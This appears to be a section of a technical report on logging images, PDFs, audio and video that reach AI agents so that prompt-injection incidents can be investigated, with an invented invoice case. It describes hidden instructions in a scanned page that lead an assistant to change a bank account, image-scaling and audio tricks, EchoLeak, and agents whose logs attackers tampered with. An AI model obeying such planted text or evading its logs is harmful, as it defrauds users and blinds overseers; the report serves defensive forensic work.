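The image a model receives from a PDF page depends on the rendering resolution. A line of 4-point type is about eight pixels high at 150 dots per inch but only four at 72, where a model may be unable to read it. If the PDF names a font without including it, the rendering program substitutes one from the computer it runs on, so the recipe has to list the installed fonts too. Only some programs draw comments and form fields. Rendering also resamples scanned pages. If the scan in the invented invoice has 300 dots per inch, rendering the page at 150 halves its width and height in pixels, and a finer scan is reduced more.

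Audio software resamples recordings in time. Reducing a recording from 48,000 samples per second to 16,000 keeps a third of the samples. The new rate can represent tones only up to 8,000 hertz, half the sampling rate, so the software should filter out anything higher first. Without that filter, a tone at 15,000 hertz, which many adults can't hear, becomes a clearly audible one at 1,000 hertz. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the abstract of a Black Hat Europe talk on the Trail of Bits work, includes audio transformations among the steps that attackers could exploit.

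Mixing stereo channels into one can remove speech altogether. If both channels carry the same voice but one waveform is inverted, someone wearing headphones hears the voice, but averaging the channels produces silence. Developers also drop channels on purpose. In *Gemini downsamples audio files to a 16 Kbps bitrate?*, a question on Google's developer forum, a developer describes keeping only the left channel and cutting out silent parts before sending recordings to Gemini. The original recording could then include a speaker on the right channel whose voice never reached the model.

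For video, preprocessing mainly determines which frames the model receives. Google's documentation, quoted by Flipp_Fuzz in *Is audio in videos really processed at 1Kbps and not 16Kbps?*, gives a rate of one frame per second for uploaded videos. At that rate, the model receives 60 of the 1,800 frames in a one-minute clip recorded at 30 frames per second. An investigator watching the clip might miss words in a single frame that the model received, or notice words that fell between two selected frames and never reached the model. The quoted passage does not specify which frame the system takes from each second. An operator that selects the frames itself can save those 60 images, or at least their exact positions in the video and the name and version of the decoding software.

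### Preprocessing that the customer cannot see

When a provider converts the file on its own servers, the customer can save only what it sent. The big providers document part of this conversion. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* includes code that calculates an image's size after Claude resizes it. By that code, an A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch shrinks from 1,240 by 1,754 pixels to 924 by 1,307 on older Claude models, and Anthropic then pads the right and bottom edges to fill whole patches. Models from Claude 4.7 onwards receive the scan at full resolution.

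The table applies the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish to one picture of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels.

| Model and setting | Size after resizing, in pixels | Reduction factor per side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 4,096 × 4,096 | None |
| GPT-5.5, default | 3,200 × 3,200 | 1.3 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,932 × 1,932 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 1,600 × 1,600 | 2.6 |
| Older Claude models | 1,092 × 1,092 | 3.8 |
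| GPT-6 Astra, "low" detail | 512 × 512 | 8 |

None of these is close to the 64 by 64 pixels at which Zhao and colleagues' pictures worked best, and OpenAI's newest models don't shrink the picture at all by default. The risk from provider-side resizing is probably lower than it was in August 2025, at least for customers who keep these defaults. The rules also change, so an investigator also needs a copy of those that applied when the image was processed. For example, an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation gave one limit for all images, with a long edge of 1,568 pixels and about 1,600 tokens.

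Neither company's guide names the resampling method, so a customer who has the original file and knows the final size still can't rebuild the processed input exactly. At the factor of 3.8 for older Claude models, nearest neighbour would use about 7% of the original pixels and area resampling would use all of them. Rebuilding the input is more complicated with Cohere, another model company, which cuts a detailed image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and adds a preview tile of the same size, so its model can receive a picture at two scales in one request.

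Attackers can work out some details that the documentation omits. Trail of Bits sent test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and identified each system's resampling method from the distortions. An investigator could do the same, but the result would describe the system on the day of the test, which may be months after the incident.

Audio documentation can be harder to interpret. Google's *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API* gives a "16 Kbps data resolution", which could mean 16,000 bits or 16,000 samples per second. In *About gemini audio input*, on Google's forum, woodstick asked whether it meant 2,000 samples per second at 8 bits each. That would remove every tone above 1,000 hertz and much of what makes speech intelligible, whereas 16,000 samples per second would preserve speech well. The reply did not settle the sample rate or bit depth. For the soundtrack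 of an uploaded video, the passage that Flipp_Fuzz quoted gives only 1 Kbps, so the same voice message may reach the model in a different form when uploaded as video rather than audio.

Customers can avoid some of this uncertainty by resizing images themselves and saving what they send. Anthropic offers a setting that rejects an oversized image with an error instead of shrinking it, although padding, format conversion and orientation correction still happen. It also rejects oversized screenshots that an application returns to Claude's tools for operating a computer or browser. The developer has to shrink those before sending them, and can log the smaller version then.

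If an image has already been processed without these precautions, the token count in an operational log may help show whether it was reduced. The A4 scan uses 2,835 tokens at full size and 1,551 after the reduction for older Claude models. The logged total also includes the request's text, but a difference of nearly 1,300 tokens is easy to spot in a short request.

Customers have less control over PDFs. They can't set the dimensions of the page images Anthropic produces, and the setting that rejects oversized images doesn't apply to them. A customer could render the pages itself, save them and send them as ordinary images, but it would also have to extract and send the text. In the invented invoice case, the company sent the PDF as it was, so only the provider could have saved the page images the model received.

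## What should be recorded for each non-text input?

The questions an investigator asks after an attack are a good guide to what a log should contain. The table pairs each question with the fields used to answer it.

| Question | What to record | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| What arrived? | The original file or a pointer to a stored copy, with its cryptographic hash, type and size | Nobody can search the file for a hidden instruction, or tell whether a file that turns up later is the same one |
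| Where did it come from? | The sender, web address or repository commit, and the time of receipt or fetching | The investigator can't trace the attacker or find other recipients |
| What did the model receive? | The processed input, or its hash and the preprocessing recipe | A file can look harmless although the model received legible instructions |
| Where was it in the model's input? | Its position and the label that the software gave it | An attachment looks the same as the user's own words |
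| Which system read it? | Versions and settings of the model, the surrounding software and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | A replay may test a different system |
| Did a filter check it? | Each filter's name, version and verdict, and the parts it examined | A file that no filter examined looks the same as one that passed |
| What did the system do next? | Later tool calls with their exact values and results, and any approval | The log contains a suspicious file but no link to the damage |
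| Who was involved? | The user and the session | Suspicion may fall on the wrong employee |

When a field has no value, the log should record why. If the entry reads "The provider did not return the page images", an investigator knows to ask the provider, whereas a blank field could also mean that the logging software failed.

A pointer to a file is enough only if it leads to a copy that the operator controls and nobody can overwrite. Some storage systems name each file after its cryptographic hash, so a changed file gets a new name and the old pointer can't lead to it. The log should record both the file type the sender declared and the type the software detected, because a file called invoice.pdf may not be a PDF.

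The visible sender of an email is easy to forge, so the log should also include the message identifier and the result of the mail server's check on the sender. For a web page, it should include the final address after any redirects. For a file from a repository, it should include the commit, which identifies the exact version of the project, so that investigators can still find the file if someone has since replaced it.

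A file's position in the input can affect how strongly it influences the model. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that a model is more likely to follow text near the end of a long input, and they recommend logging where the software inserted any outside content. If an assistant receives forty invoices in one request, the logged positions also let an investigator reconstruct the request in its original order.

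The record of an approval needs more detail than a name and a time. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a teaching example in which an agent emails an attachment to someone outside a firm after a user confirms in the chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one for that email. The firm's policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, so the email broke the policy. In the invented invoice case, an entry reading "approved by employee" would not show whether the employee had seen the new account number. The entry should contain that number and whatever else the approval screen displayed. Even then, as Zhao notes, it can't show what the person understood.

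Some relevant events don't belong to any one file. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) lists memory updates, permission checks, the use of passwords and keys, network requests and outgoing messages among the events to log. The record of a memory update needs a link to the files that the model had received when it made the update.

### Extra fields for each format

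A PDF can contain form fields, comments, attached files, and layers that a viewer shows or hides. It can also contain earlier versions of its pages, because some programs save changes at the end of the file and leave the old content in place. The log should list the layers and show which ones the rendering program drew. Each attached file needs its own entry with the hash of the PDF that contained it. The software should also keep the extracted text of each page with the page image, so that an investigator can compare them. Hidden sheets in a spreadsheet and speaker notes in a presentation should be recorded too, since software may extract text from them that the user never saw.

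For an image, it also helps to record the dimensions, any transparent areas, the number of frames, and the orientation setting that software uses to rotate the picture. If the operator's software copied a caption from the metadata into the request, the log should include the caption and its origin.

An audio entry needs the sample rate, number of channels, duration and compression format, along with any stretches that the software removed. A transcript can go beside the recording, labelled with the name and version of the speech recogniser. In a live conversation, the system receives sound in small pieces instead of a file, so the operator has to save the pieces in order, with the time of each one, and calculate a hash when the conversation ends.

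For video, the log should record the frame rate, the exact position of every frame the model received, and what happened to the soundtrack and subtitles. A ten-minute clip sampled once per second yields 600 positions, which take up only a few kilobytes.

An agent's own screenshots come from the runtime, the software that passes inputs to the model and carries out its tool calls. The runtime should save the original file of each screenshot, along with the page's address, the time, the window size, the scroll position, and the click or keystroke that followed.

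### What the two kinds of hash prove

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a supplier hands over a PDF in April and its hash matches one in the March log, the investigator can treat the two files as identical. The match doesn't show who sent the file, and it shows that the file existed in March only if the log entry dates from then. A failed match is less informative, because opening a PDF and saving it again usually changes some bytes, which produces an unrelated hash even if every page looks the same.

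Investigators can't reconstruct a deleted file from its hash alone. The invented invoice has 300,000 bytes, or 2.4 million bits, so there are 2^2,400,000 possible files of that length but only 2^256 hashes. On average, 2^2,399,744 of those files share each hash, and the hash doesn't show which one was the original. But it can confirm a guess. Someone who had all of an uncompressed file except an eight-digit account number could try all 100 million possible numbers until the hash matched. Anyone who obtained the log could do this too, so hashing a short, predictable piece of private data doesn't keep it secret.

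A perceptual hash helps find files that look or sound alike. A simple version for images, the difference hash, shrinks a picture to eight rows of nine grey pixels and compares each pixel with its neighbour on the right, writing a 1 if the neighbour is brighter and a 0 if not. The eight comparisons in each row give 64 bits in total. The hashes of two copies of a photograph saved at different quality settings usually differ in only a few bits, while two random 64-bit strings differ in 32 on average. The software reports a match when two hashes differ in fewer bits than a limit the operator chooses, such as 10.

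Perceptual hashes let an investigator who has the malicious scan search other employees' records for resaved or resized copies, which a cryptographic hash would miss. But a match shows only that the files look alike, which means little for business documents. On a nine-by-eight grid, invoices made from the same template look nearly identical and a line of small, pale type disappears, so a legitimate invoice and one with a hidden instruction could have exactly the same perceptual hash.

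An attacker can also avoid a match by cropping, rotating or mirroring a picture, or by adding a border, because these changes move its contents to different cells of the grid. On a mostly white page, many neighbouring cells have almost the same brightness, so darkening an area too slightly for a person to notice can flip a bit of the hash. The attacker can keep copies from matching one another by giving each recipient's copy a different faint background. A search that finds no matches therefore doesn't prove that nobody else received the file. A perceptual hash also can't restore a deleted picture, since 64 bits hold at most a rough impression of where it was light and dark.

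### A record for the invented invoice

The following record and the case it describes are invented. The record covers the PDF's arrival on 3 March, the assistant's reading of it on 6 March, and the tool call that followed. The longer hashes are shortened, and the field names are arbitrary, since existing logging schemas use their own.

```json
{
  "case": "invented example",
  "received": {
    "entry": 1,
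    "time": "2026-03-03T08:14:09Z",
    "file": {
      "id": "file-0412",
      "stored_copy": "evidence/b71e...4c09",
      "sha256": "b71e...4c09",
      "type_declared": "PDF",
      "type_detected": "PDF",
      "bytes": 300000,
      "layers": 0,
      "attachments": 0,
      "pages": [
        {"number": 1, "text_layer": true},
        {"number": 2, "text_layer": false, "scan_dpi": 300,
         "perceptual_hash": "e0c4b2d1a89f3370"}
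      ]
    },
    "source": {
      "channel": "email",
      "sender": "accounts@supplier.example",
      "message_id": "m-77120",
      "sender_check": "passed"
    }
  },
  "read": {
    "entry": 2,
    "time": "2026-03-06T10:42:05Z",
    "user": "employee-118",
    "session": "s-2207",
    "request": "Please prepare this week's payments.",
    "file": "file-0412",
    "position": "after the request, attachment 1 of 1",
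    "label": "external document",
    "sent_as": "original PDF",
    "processed_input": "page images made by provider, not returned",
    "model": "example-model-2026-02",
    "system_prompt_sha256": "08da...f35e",
    "software": "invoice-assistant 4.1",
    "filters": [
      {"name": "text-filter 3.2",
       "examined": "extracted text of page 1",
       "not_examined": "page 2",
       "verdict": "nothing found"}
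    ]
  },
  "acted": {
    "entry": 3,
    "time": "2026-03-06T10:42:31Z",
    "session": "s-2207",
    "tool": "change_bank_account",
    "arguments": {"supplier": "S-051", "new_account": "50718264"},
    "files_in_input": ["file-0412"],
    "approval": "none required by settings",
    "result": "accepted",
    "payment_service_reference": "p-90313"
  }
}
```

An investigator can learn from this record that the only filter never examined the scanned page, that the employee's request contained no account number, and that one outside file was in the model's input when it made the tool call. The investigator can also examine page 2 in the stored copy. The page images are missing, but the entry gives the reason, so the investigator can ask the provider for them before its retention period ends. The sender check shows only that the email came through a server authorised to send for that address,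 which would also be true if an attacker had taken over the supplier's mailbox.

### Three kinds of cause

A file is only one part of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator needs to explain the whole incident. It borrows from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. For AI agents, it distinguishes three kinds of cause.

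System factors stay the same wherever someone uses the agent. They include its training data, the feedback and learning methods that shaped it, its system prompt, and its scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to users and tools. Contextual factors come from a particular task or setting, such as a vague request, a tool with excessive access, or a web page with a prompt injection. Cognitive errors are failures to notice an input, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry the action out. The term describes observable flaws in what the agent does, and Ezell and colleagues stress that it doesn't imply human-like thought. In their account, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come immediately before the harm.

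The table combines the information they call for with a possible use of it in the invented invoice case.

| Kind of cause | Information that helps to test it | Use in the invented invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | System prompts, logs of the scaffolding, documentation, change logs, and materials such as the code itself | Finding out why the software let a scanned page through unchecked |
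| Contextual factors | User prompts, outside information given to the model, and details of each tool | Finding the instruction on page 2 and establishing what the payment tool allowed |
| Cognitive errors | Reasoning traces, responses and actions, and metadata such as times and identifiers | Checking whether the model treated words in the scan as a request from the employee |

Responses, metadata and reasoning traces (the text a model produces while working towards an answer) also help to test system and contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues warn that the traces don't always reflect how the model reached its output. The investigator may also need the exact configuration and access to the model, mainly to reconstruct the incident.

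The main example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could get the assistant to reveal confidential data without any action by the user, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The public advisories describe the attack but not why Copilot complied. It may have mistaken the attacker's words for a user's request, or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To tell which, an investigator would need the email that Copilot processed, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces, and documents about Copilot's defences before and after the fix.

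Much of this material is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what an operator should keep for investigators who ask. A report would contain a redacted activity log, the exact model and system versions, and basic facts about the tools. The operator would keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers. It would also keep details of each tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

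They advise storing complete logs for a default period and extending that period when an incident needs further investigation. Agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases may justify longer storage even without an incident. They cite Anthropic as a model. In 2025, it kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies.

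Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their data unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may then be impossible. They suggest that strict eligibility rules could compensate by reducing the rate of certain incidents, such as misuse. Such rules would do less to prevent attacks on customers, because a trustworthy company can still receive a malicious invoice. With zero data retention, the company's own log may be the only record of what it sent to the model.

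The framework's call for complete inputs would cover images, documents and recordings. But Ezell and colleagues mention non-text inputs only in passing and don't explain whether a complete input means the original file, the processed input or both. They do note that a browsing agent's log may consist of screenshots that don't show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

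### Logging at each stage

Zhang and colleagues focus more on catching attacks while a system is running. They adapt endpoint detection and response, in which security staff monitor an organisation's computers for signs of intrusion and act on any they find. Their proposal covers fourteen kinds of threat and assigns signals to eight stages of a request. The table gives examples.

| Stage | What happens | Examples of what to log |
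|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user submits a request | The raw text, invisible characters, file metadata and scan results |
| 2 | The application looks up the available tools | Unexpected fields or oversized text in the reply |
| 3 | The application sends the combined input to the model, which may also use a database or memory | The position of outside content; the source and hash of each retrieved passage; changes to memory |
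| 4 | The model plans its next steps | The number of steps, tokens used and repeated plans |
| 5 | The application carries out tool calls | Unusual values, permission checks and missing approvals |
| 6 | The application combines the results into a final input | The position of tool results, and conflicts between versions of the same content |
| 7 | The model writes its answer | Sensitive data in the answer |
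| 8 | The user receives the answer | Differences between the model's answer and the delivered version |

Zhang and colleagues propose logging whether an input's metadata or OCR text contains commands, and whether different versions of the input disagree, such as an image's OCR text and its caption. Their example of an attack is a harmless-looking picture of a privacy policy, with inconspicuous text that OCR software later extracts as instructions. They also suggest recording when one step's output becomes another step's input, which would help investigators trace saved notes that influence a later session.

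These signals can miss whatever OCR and captions miss, such as slanted text and pictures without words. Under the proposal, the operator also doesn't have to keep the original file. Without that file, nobody can check an entry such as "OCR found no instructions", which records only one program's result at the time it ran.

Zhang and colleagues' position paper includes no test of how many attacks their monitoring would catch. They acknowledge that strict rules would flag legitimate instructions, while lenient ones would miss attacks. Inspecting every input with a language model would also slow the system down, so they recommend first running fixed checks that need little compute and using the model only for risky or ambiguous cases. Operators could reasonably use these signals to decide which files to examine first, while keeping the files and complete inputs that an investigation needs.

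### Append-only storage and hash chains

An attacker who gets into a system may try to erase the evidence, and an operator may also want to alter a log after an incident. Append-only storage lets software add entries but not change or delete them. For example, some cloud services can lock stored objects, and Linux can mark a file as append-only, though someone with full administrative rights can remove the mark. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cautions that an append-only log under the operator's control still requires others to trust the operator.

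A hash chain makes changes detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate computer, uses the rule

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ)

where hₙ is the hash of entry n and eₙ is its content. The software writes the content in a fixed order and format, so that the same fields always give the same hash. The table applies the rule to the three events in the invented invoice record, with made-up hashes of four characters.

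| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company receives the PDF with hash b71e...4c09 | 0000 | 5a1c |
| 2 | The model receives the PDF | 5a1c | 93f0 |
| 3 | The assistant changes the account number | 93f0 | c27e |

Suppose someone replaces the PDF's hash in entry 1 to pass off a clean invoice as the one that arrived. The entry's own hash should then change from 5a1c to d804. If the forger updates it, it no longer matches the 5a1c recorded in entry 2, and the chain breaks there. Deleting entry 2 instead would leave a gap in the numbering, and the previous hash recorded in entry 3 would not match any earlier entry.

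The forger can repair the chain by recalculating every later entry, which takes a fraction of a second, but the last hash will no longer be c27e. An auditor who received c27e on 6 March can detect the forgery, as long as the forger can't change the auditor's copy. If someone removed entry 3, entries 1 and 2 would still form a valid chain, but the auditor could detect the removal from the same copy. If an operator sends out the latest hash once an hour, at most the last hour's entries can be changed without detection.

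Linking log entries by hash is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and describes how Crosby and Wallach later arranged log entries in a tree. This lets an auditor confirm that one entry belongs to a log of a million by checking about 20 hashes instead of recalculating the whole chain. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, applied a related design across the internet.

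Each entry should contain the file's hash, and the file itself should be stored separately. The operator can then delete the file when its retention period ends without invalidating the chain. *aiAuthZ* follows the same principle by erasing old encrypted contents and leaving the entries in place.

### Why the runtime has to write the log

A valid chain doesn't prove that the entries are true or that none are missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for protected agent logs, states that it doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the log. The record's reliability therefore depends on who writes it.

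The runtime is a better choice than the model for writing the log because it handles every input and tool call but doesn't follow instructions in the files it passes on. If an agent writes its own log through a tool call, a hidden instruction could tell the model to skip an entry or make a false one. The runtime can write one entry before the model receives the file and another before a tool acts, so evidence remains even if the system crashes halfway.

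The agent also must not be able to alter the runtime's log. Pirch and colleagues tested this on four agents that run on a user's own computer and can read files, send messages and execute commands. An attacker who could only send messages to the agent managed to tamper with the log files of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but not those of Nanobot. The researchers counted an attack as successful if any of up to three attempts worked, so the result shows that tampering is possible but not how often it would work. They recommend giving only the runtime permission to write to the log, and using append-only or tamper-evident storage.

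Runtimes can produce misleading logs as well. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness, the code that runs the agent, wrote the record. They gave one harness a hash chain, then made it leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28. They also found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left gaps without any tampering. It refused some of the model's replies, for example when a reply contained several tool calls, and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model.

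Zhao gives a general argument for why no seal on the operator's own log can solve this. An agent that makes three payments and records them all leaves the same log, with the same signatures and hashes, as one that also makes a fourth payment without recording it. No check of that log alone can tell the two cases apart, but a record from a separate source can if the fourth payment had to pass through that source.

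Dai and colleagues tested this remedy by keeping a ledger, outside the harness, of the traffic between the harness and the model. Comparing the ledger with the harness's record revealed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a different set of runs, a model that read only the harness's record noticed 49% of altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of unaltered ones, while a majority of human readers noticed 37%. All the runs involved programming tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how well a ledger would cover images or recordings. A ledger of model traffic would include a file sent inside a request, but only the reference to a file sent by web address or identifier.

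The company in the invented invoice case already has two separate sources, the mail server's list of messages and the payment service's list of account changes. They are useful as long as the assistant and its runtime can't edit them. An account change without a matching tool call means either that the runtime failed to log the call or that someone changed the account another way. If a logged tool call has no matching account change, the call may have failed, or the log entry may be false.

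## What do current logging tools keep by default?

Operators usually turn on a logging tool that comes with their cloud platform or add a logging library to their own program. OpenTelemetry, Amazon and Google offer tools that can save the files a model receives, but this feature is off by default in all of them.

### OpenTelemetry's default record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common way to report what they are doing, so that a company can change monitoring products without rewriting its software. Its basic record is the span, which describes one step of a trace, such as a single call to a model. Its semantic conventions set names and rules for the fields in a span. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, a Python developer who uses OpenAI's library can produce spans that follow these conventions with one extra line of code, but the spans leave out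 prompts and answers unless the developer separately chooses to record them.

As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires fields for the type of operation and the provider's name, and recommends fields for token counts and the reason the model stopped. The messages sent to the model, its answers and the system prompt are opt-in, so the software leaves them out unless the operator asks for them.

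For the employee's request of 6 March in the invented invoice case, the default record might contain these two spans, with invented values:

```json
[
  {
    "span": "chat example-model-2026-02",
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "chat",
    "gen_ai.provider.name": "example-provider",
    "gen_ai.request.model": "example-model-2026-02",
    "gen_ai.response.finish_reasons": ["tool_calls"],
    "gen_ai.usage.input_tokens": 6200,
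    "gen_ai.usage.output_tokens": 58
  },
  {
    "span": "execute_tool change_bank_account",
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "change_bank_account",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call-0093"
  }
]
```

The new account number is missing because the values passed to a tool, and the tool's results, are also recorded only if the operator opts in. An operator who hopes to rely on tool calls instead of files therefore has to change the default too. An investigator could learn from these spans that the assistant changed a bank account, and could guess from the 6,200 input tokens that the model had received more than one sentence, but could not identify the PDF from them.

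OpenTelemetry leaves content out because it is often large and sensitive. Storing it costs money and may conflict with regulations, and people with access to operational data aren't always allowed to read users' messages. These are good reasons to keep files out of traces, but they don't rule out keeping a copy somewhere with stricter access.

OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle content. By default, the software records none. The second option is to record the content on the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this best where the volume is manageable and the storage complies with applicable privacy rules, for example during testing. The third is to store the content elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems when volume or sensitive data is a concern, partly because the separate store can have its own access rules.

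The second pattern works poorly for files. Images and documents can exceed monitoring products' size limit for a single field, and OpenTelemetry allows the software to shorten individual messages, which can cut off an encoded file.

### Inline data, links and file identifiers

When content recording is turned on, the record keeps messages in the order the software sent them, and each message is a list of parts. OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util*, the June 2026 documentation for a Python library, defines three types of part for files, one for each way of sending a file to a provider. A Blob contains the bytes of a file sent inside the request, a File contains the identifier of an uploaded file, and a Uri contains the file's address.

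Blob is the only type that lets an investigator recover the file from the record itself, because the other two save only a reference, even when content recording is on. An operator can avoid relying on references by downloading every file and sending it inline, so that the log and the provider receive the same bytes.

None of the three types has a field for a cryptographic hash, the sender or the preprocessing recipe, so an operator has to add these. Software can hash a Blob later, but not a file recorded only by its address.

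Searching for documents may also be unreliable. Each part has a field for the kind of data. The library suggests "image", "video" and "audio" but accepts any word, so one program might label a PDF "document" and another "pdf", and a search for one label would miss the other. A separate field for the file format, such as application/pdf, would be better to search, but it can be empty.

### The upload hook

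The third usage pattern can use a hook, a point at which the logging library runs code the operator chose. The library passes this code the complete inputs, outputs and system prompt, and the code can upload them to separate storage. Libraries don't have to support hooks, so an operator has to check whether its library does.

OpenTelemetry recommends that libraries run the hook even when the operator has turned off content on spans, and even for requests that sampling excludes. Sampling keeps only a fraction of traces, usually to save money. A file can therefore be kept when the span that would have pointed to it is not. An investigator may then have the malicious invoice but no record of which request it belonged to.

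The Python library includes a hook that uploads content to a folder or a cloud storage address. By default, its queue holds 20 uploads, and it drops new ones when the queue is full. A burst of requests could therefore leave gaps in the saved content, and an attacker who can send many files at once might cause one on purpose. If a hook fails, the library logs the error and lets the application continue. If the library can't find the hook named in the settings, it substitutes one that does nothing, so a misspelled name could stop files from being saved while the assistant keeps working.

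Losing a record rather than interrupting the service makes sense for monitoring, but an operator whose agent can change bank details may prefer to block the payment tool until the file is safely stored. The hook isn't suited to that, because the library runs it when the model call is complete. If the application crashes during the call, the hook may never upload the file.

A hook can also edit the messages, for example to remove personal data, and OpenTelemetry recommends recording the edited version in the spans. This helps privacy, but an investigator could mistake the edited text for what the model received. The operator should record that the hook edited the messages and which version of the hook was running.

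### No common format for references

After a file is uploaded, the log record needs a reference to the stored copy. OpenTelemetry's April 2026 text had no standard format for these references. It contained only a note to document "a common approach to record references to externally stored content".

The project had already considered a proposal to reserve the name blob_ref for such references (michaelsafyan, 2024, *Add the concept of Blob Reference Properties*). At a meeting on 18 November 2024, participants worried that it could encourage people to put large values on spans, and suggested a special type of event instead. A year later an automated program marked the proposal as inactive, then closed it on 7 December 2025.

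OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to a new repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). It created the repository on 5 May and had 123 open issues there by 22 May (OpenTelemetry, 2026). In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software company TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) reports that the conventions were still marked as in development and the repository had no official release as of 21 August. A draft there may now cover references, but logging tools had no released version to follow by that date.

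In the meantime, companies choose their own names for these references. An investigator with records from two products may have to search each set differently to find all the stored files. Wang also warns that examples in older articles and software may use field names that have since changed, so the record should include which version of the conventions the software followed.

### Amazon Bedrock

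Amazon Bedrock, which gives Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers access to models from several companies, can log each request and answer. Logging is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* (September 2026). A customer who turns it on chooses which types of data to log and where to send them. The destinations are CloudWatch Logs, a service for storing and searching log entries, and S3, a file storage service.

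The console, the website where customers change their settings, lets them log four types of data: text, image, embedding and video. Customers can also change the settings from a program, through the API, and AWS's *put_model_invocation_logging_configuration* (March 2026) lists a fifth option there, for audio. A customer who selects all four types in the console could reasonably believe that Bedrock is logging everything, and later find that a supplier's voice message is missing. AWS's description of the console may be out of date, so the safest check is to retrieve the current settings through the API and look at the audio value.

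Neither list has a switch for documents. When a customer uses Converse, Bedrock's common interface to different models, AWS logs both images and documents to S3 if the customer has turned on S3 delivery and image logging. Bedrock therefore saves the invented invoice only if the customer has ticked a box labelled "Image", which someone who thinks of invoices as text could easily leave unticked.

Bedrock also logs only requests sent to one set of web addresses, the bedrock-runtime endpoint. AWS doesn't log calls to another endpoint, bedrock-mantle, which offers some of the same interfaces. The logging settings apply to a single Region, a geographical group of AWS data centres, so an application that uses models in two Regions needs logging turned on in both. If an assistant has no log entries, it may have made no calls, or it may have used an endpoint or Region that wasn't logged.

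A faulty or compromised agent runtime can't simply leave a call out of Bedrock's logs, as it could with logs it writes itself, because Bedrock fills in every field except the optional tags that the caller adds. This makes Bedrock's logs similar to the separate ledger that Dai and colleagues used to check an agent's log. The logs remain independent of the runtime only if it has no permission to change the logging settings or delete stored entries.

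Bedrock also records the identity that made the call, but this may be the assistant's account rather than the employee's. If a whole company shares one assistant, every entry could contain the same identity. The operator can add an employee or session identifier as a tag, but this only helps if it is done before the incident.

### What CloudWatch keeps of an image

Bedrock includes the request and the answer in a log entry only if each is at most 100 KB. It stores larger ones, and binary data such as images, as separate objects in S3 and puts a reference to their location in the entry. If S3 is set up and the right data types are selected, an investigator can follow that reference and recover the file as the application sent it. The S3 copy doesn't show what the model received after any further preprocessing.

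A customer can instead log to CloudWatch alone, and the S3 location for large data is then optional. Suppose the invented company doesn't set one. Its 300 KB invoice takes up about 400 KB when encoded as text, four times the limit for a log entry, so it isn't logged anywhere. The employee's typed sentence may be lost too, because it is in the same oversized request.

The entry would still contain the time, the model, the identity that made the call, a request number and the token counts. AWS doesn't document what appears in place of the missing request. An investigator could tell from the remaining fields that the model received a large input, but not whether it was an image, a PDF or a long conversation.

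The log might keep an image of up to about 75 KB, which fits into a 100 KB request once encoded. But AWS also states that log entries leave out binary data such as images, and it is unclear whether this applies to images that the application has encoded as text. Operators should test this before relying on it.

The model's answer is usually short enough to be logged in full. In the invented case, the log could therefore contain the complete tool call with the new account number, but not the invoice the number came from. An investigator might conclude that the model made the number up.

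Bedrock doesn't set a schedule for deleting logs from either destination. The logs are in the customer's own storage, and the customer decides how long to keep them. AWS writes that "logs are stored until the logging configuration is deleted", which probably means that deleting the configuration stops Bedrock from adding new entries, not that it deletes old ones.

### Request logging on Google Cloud

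Google's platform for business customers can log requests to Gemini and to Anthropic's Claude models. According to Google Cloud documentation from July 2026, the customer has to turn logging on and choose a table in BigQuery, Google's database for analysing large amounts of data. The table has a field for the full request, so it should contain any file included in the request itself, but not a file that the request only links to.

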